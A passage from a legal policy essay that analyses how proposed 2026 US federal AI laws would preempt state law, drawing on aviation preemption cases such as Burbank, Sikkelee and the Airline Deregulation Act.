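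| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | No blanket protection for developers |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | General law survives |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Only functions that Congress expressly takes over | Suits survive outside those functions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | General law survives, but licensed reviewers get immunity |

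The moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill shows that a clause can be explicit and still unclear. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) recounts that it would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI for ten years. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, this would have blocked wrongful death suits, because the Supreme Court counts common law as a form of regulation. But in *Sprietsma*, the propeller case, the Court read "a law or regulation" to mean only enacted rules, partly because the boat statute had a savings clause. Under that reading, the moratorium would not have blocked such suits. A later version exempted generally applicable laws, which would have made the suits less likely to be blocked.

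The White House's phrase "undue burdens" would require judges to estimate costs. The trial judge in *Burbank* did so by assuming that every city had copied a curfew that affected one scheduled flight a week. Judges would have to decide whether to count the cost of an AI law alone or of fifty similar laws, and they could reach opposite results.

The Great American AI Act draft is more precise. Its definition of "development" covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. No existing statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock considers it narrower than the airline statute's "related to" but expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its label. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because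 the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate.

On that reading, the draft would displace much more than the state laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock lists a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and thinks some state rules on children's chatbots might be displaced too. Federal reviewers would check for catastrophes and would not replace those protections. This resembles the argument in *Martin* that the FAA's approval of a whole plane should defeat a suit over stairs the agency had barely considered.

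The draft would also reverse the usual division in aviation, where federal standards govern flying and state standards govern design. Only federal law would govern how models are made, and states would govern what happens after release. That suits AI better, since developers sell the same model nationally while hospitals and schools use it locally. The draft would also give developers some of the protection that aircraft manufacturers sought in *Sikkelee*, at least against state regulations.

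OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The words "seek to" could lead courts to examine states' motives, as they do in nuclear law. The Institute for Security and Technology predicts years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. It also warns that if Congress displaced state laws before federal evaluators had working methods, no functioning rules would be in force. Burbank's residents were in that position in 1973. Congress could prevent such a gap by letting state laws lapse only when federal rules on the same subject take effect.

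The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the draft it came from. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on the use and deployment of AI, their protections for minors and their control over their own purchasing. This would settle many of the disputes that a copy of the Aviation Act would cause. Judges would mostly not have to decide whether a disclosure law regulates safety, because the bill names disclosure.

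Two gaps remain. The summary describes the displaced duties as "new" but lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. If the final statute also said "new", states could argue that laws already in force survive. The three areas also omit state bans on releasing dangerous models, although a ban would interfere with federal control much more than a disclosure rule does. A developer would have to argue that the Secretary's power to suspend models implicitly preempts such a ban. The bill makes that power the only way to restrict a model on such grounds, but this limit applies only to federal officials.

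Under Anthropic's framework, federal law "should not be read to occupy the field" outside the functions Congress expressly takes over, and courts should resolve doubts in favor of the states. With a rule like this, Burbank could probably have kept its curfew, unless the curfew conflicted with the FAA's runway order. Anthropic also opposes any preemption unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the framework's own. The framework's list of functions Congress would take over is a little open-ended, because it includes "closely related reporting obligations" without explaining how closely related they must be.

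### Preserving the standard of care

The Aviation Act preserves "remedies", and judges disagree about whether that includes the standard of care. An AI statute that saved only "common-law remedies" would leave the same question open. Congress could avoid this by preserving every duty, standard of care and remedy under state law. If it preferred the broad-field view, it could say that federal standards alone determine whether a developer was at fault and that state law determines the damages. Either provision would have settled the main dispute in *Bradshaw*.

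None of the main proposals names the standard of care, though another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, comes close. According to the National Law Review, it would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but would expressly keep generally applicable law, including common law. Someone hurt by a model could therefore rely on state negligence law.

Exempting generally applicable law from preemption would not protect every state standard. Oklahoma's duty of "utmost care" comes from a statute about carrying passengers. If a state passed a similar statute holding AI developers to a stricter duty than other companies, the exemption would not cover it, and the duty would survive only if the preemption clause did not apply to it. A judge's ruling under ordinary negligence law that a careful developer fixes known weaknesses within days would be more likely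 to survive, even though it might have nearly the same effect.

Anthropic's text is also weak here because it protects common-law claims "outside those functions", which include catastrophic-risk testing. If the patient in the hospital example argued that the developer had tested its model badly, the developer could answer that Congress had taken over testing. Her complaint about two months of inaction after a warning would be safer from that defense, because it has little to do with testing.

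The White House framework would be the worst for her, because it would protect developers from penalties for other people's unlawful use of their models, and she was injured by criminals misusing a model. The law firm Proskauer compares the idea to Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of their users' posts, but says the limits of the proposed protection are unclear. "Penalties" could mean only government fines, or it could include damages. Even a reading between the two would leave punitive damages in doubt.

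There is a reasonable argument for some such limit, since a developer cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do. But courts applying state negligence law already consider whether a defendant should have foreseen a crime. A blanket rule would treat a developer that ignored a warning the same as one that never received any.

Congress can write a much clearer clause when it wants to displace state suits. The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed reviewer immune from suit under federal and state law for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim must prove that claim by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court. A reviewer that followed the act and the government's rules and recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The clause specifies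 the claim, the court, the standard and the effect of compliance, all of which judges have had to work out in aviation.

The clause grants immunity to firms that assess frontier models, but not to developers. This policy is harder to defend than the clause's drafting. Few firms would agree to assess these models if one disaster could bankrupt them, but immunity would also remove a reason to be thorough, leaving the risk of losing a license as the main one.

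### Approval as a defense, and standards as minimums

Congress should also decide what federal approval means in court. It could make approval a complete defense, treat it only as evidence of care, or let it defeat claims about features that the agency had specifically examined and approved. The FAA suggested something like the third option in *Sikkelee*. That option would protect an agency's considered decisions without protecting a developer from claims about dangers that no one had examined.

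Under Anthropic's framework, compliance would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability. A jury could presumably still hear that the developer had complied, as it could in *Sikkelee*. It is unclear what would happen if a verdict contradicted a specific agency decision. Because a savings clause did not prevent conflict preemption in *Geier*, Congress would need to address conflicts separately.

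OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors", though its wording leaves room for partial ones. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this is a position, not a legal standard. The blueprint makes accountability depend on how severe the harm is, while negligence liability depends on how carefully the defendant behaved. The blueprint also leaves open who could sue and whether compliance would be a defense or only evidence.

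The word "minimum" has divided courts in aviation cases and could cause similar trouble in AI law. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks while barring states from adding their own. Here, "minimum" describes what developers owe the federal government. If Congress wants to let states adopt stricter standards, it should say so explicitly.

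Vehicle emissions law offers a compromise. In 1967 Congress displaced state emission rules but let California, which already had its own, apply for a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers came to accept two standards but not more. Hung also considers waivers and federal baselines for AI. A waiver for one state would limit the burden on developers while letting that state try stricter rules, though other states might reasonably question why California should get it.

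### The Airline Deregulation Act as a precedent

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the best precedent for displacing state law without putting new federal rules in its place. Congress kept the states out of the areas it was deregulating because it wanted "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws can argue that Congress may likewise decide that no government should regulate an industry for a time.

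Bullock accepts that such a choice can be wise, but replies that the 1978 clause was narrow. It covered rates, routes and services, which federal and state officials had regulated for decades and understood well. It did not affect state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning or driving a plane on a public highway. The equivalent of the AI moratorium would have been a ban on all state laws regulating airplanes. Congress had also decided in 1978 that neither the federal government nor the states should control fares, whereas most supporters of the moratorium said federal AI rules would come later.

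Bullock's list of unaffected laws also includes state licensing of pilots. The 1978 clause did not displace those laws, but under *French* the older safety statute reserves pilot qualifications for federal law, so states have less authority over aviation than the list suggests. This helps Bullock's argument, because the broader displacement of state law came with extensive federal safety regulation.

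The 1978 act also left the FAA's safety powers in place. Airlines became free to set their own fares, but they still needed certificates and approved aircraft. An AI law modeled on the act might stop states from controlling what developers charge. But the act would be a poor model for displacing state safety laws when no federal safety regulator exists.

Supporters of early preemption have better arguments than the airline precedent. Congress now struggles to pass narrow bills one at a time, and early state rules can become hard to remove once companies have built products around them. Bullock takes these points seriously and suggests a time limit, perhaps two years, on preemption of narrowly defined kinds of state law. The Great American AI Act draft had a three-year limit, but the FRONTIER Act has none, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that it would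 permanently restrict the states.

A time limit is possible only if Congress writes the preemption clause itself. When judges infer that federal law occupies a field, they have no basis for choosing an end date. *Burbank*'s rule against city noise curfews has lasted more than fifty years.
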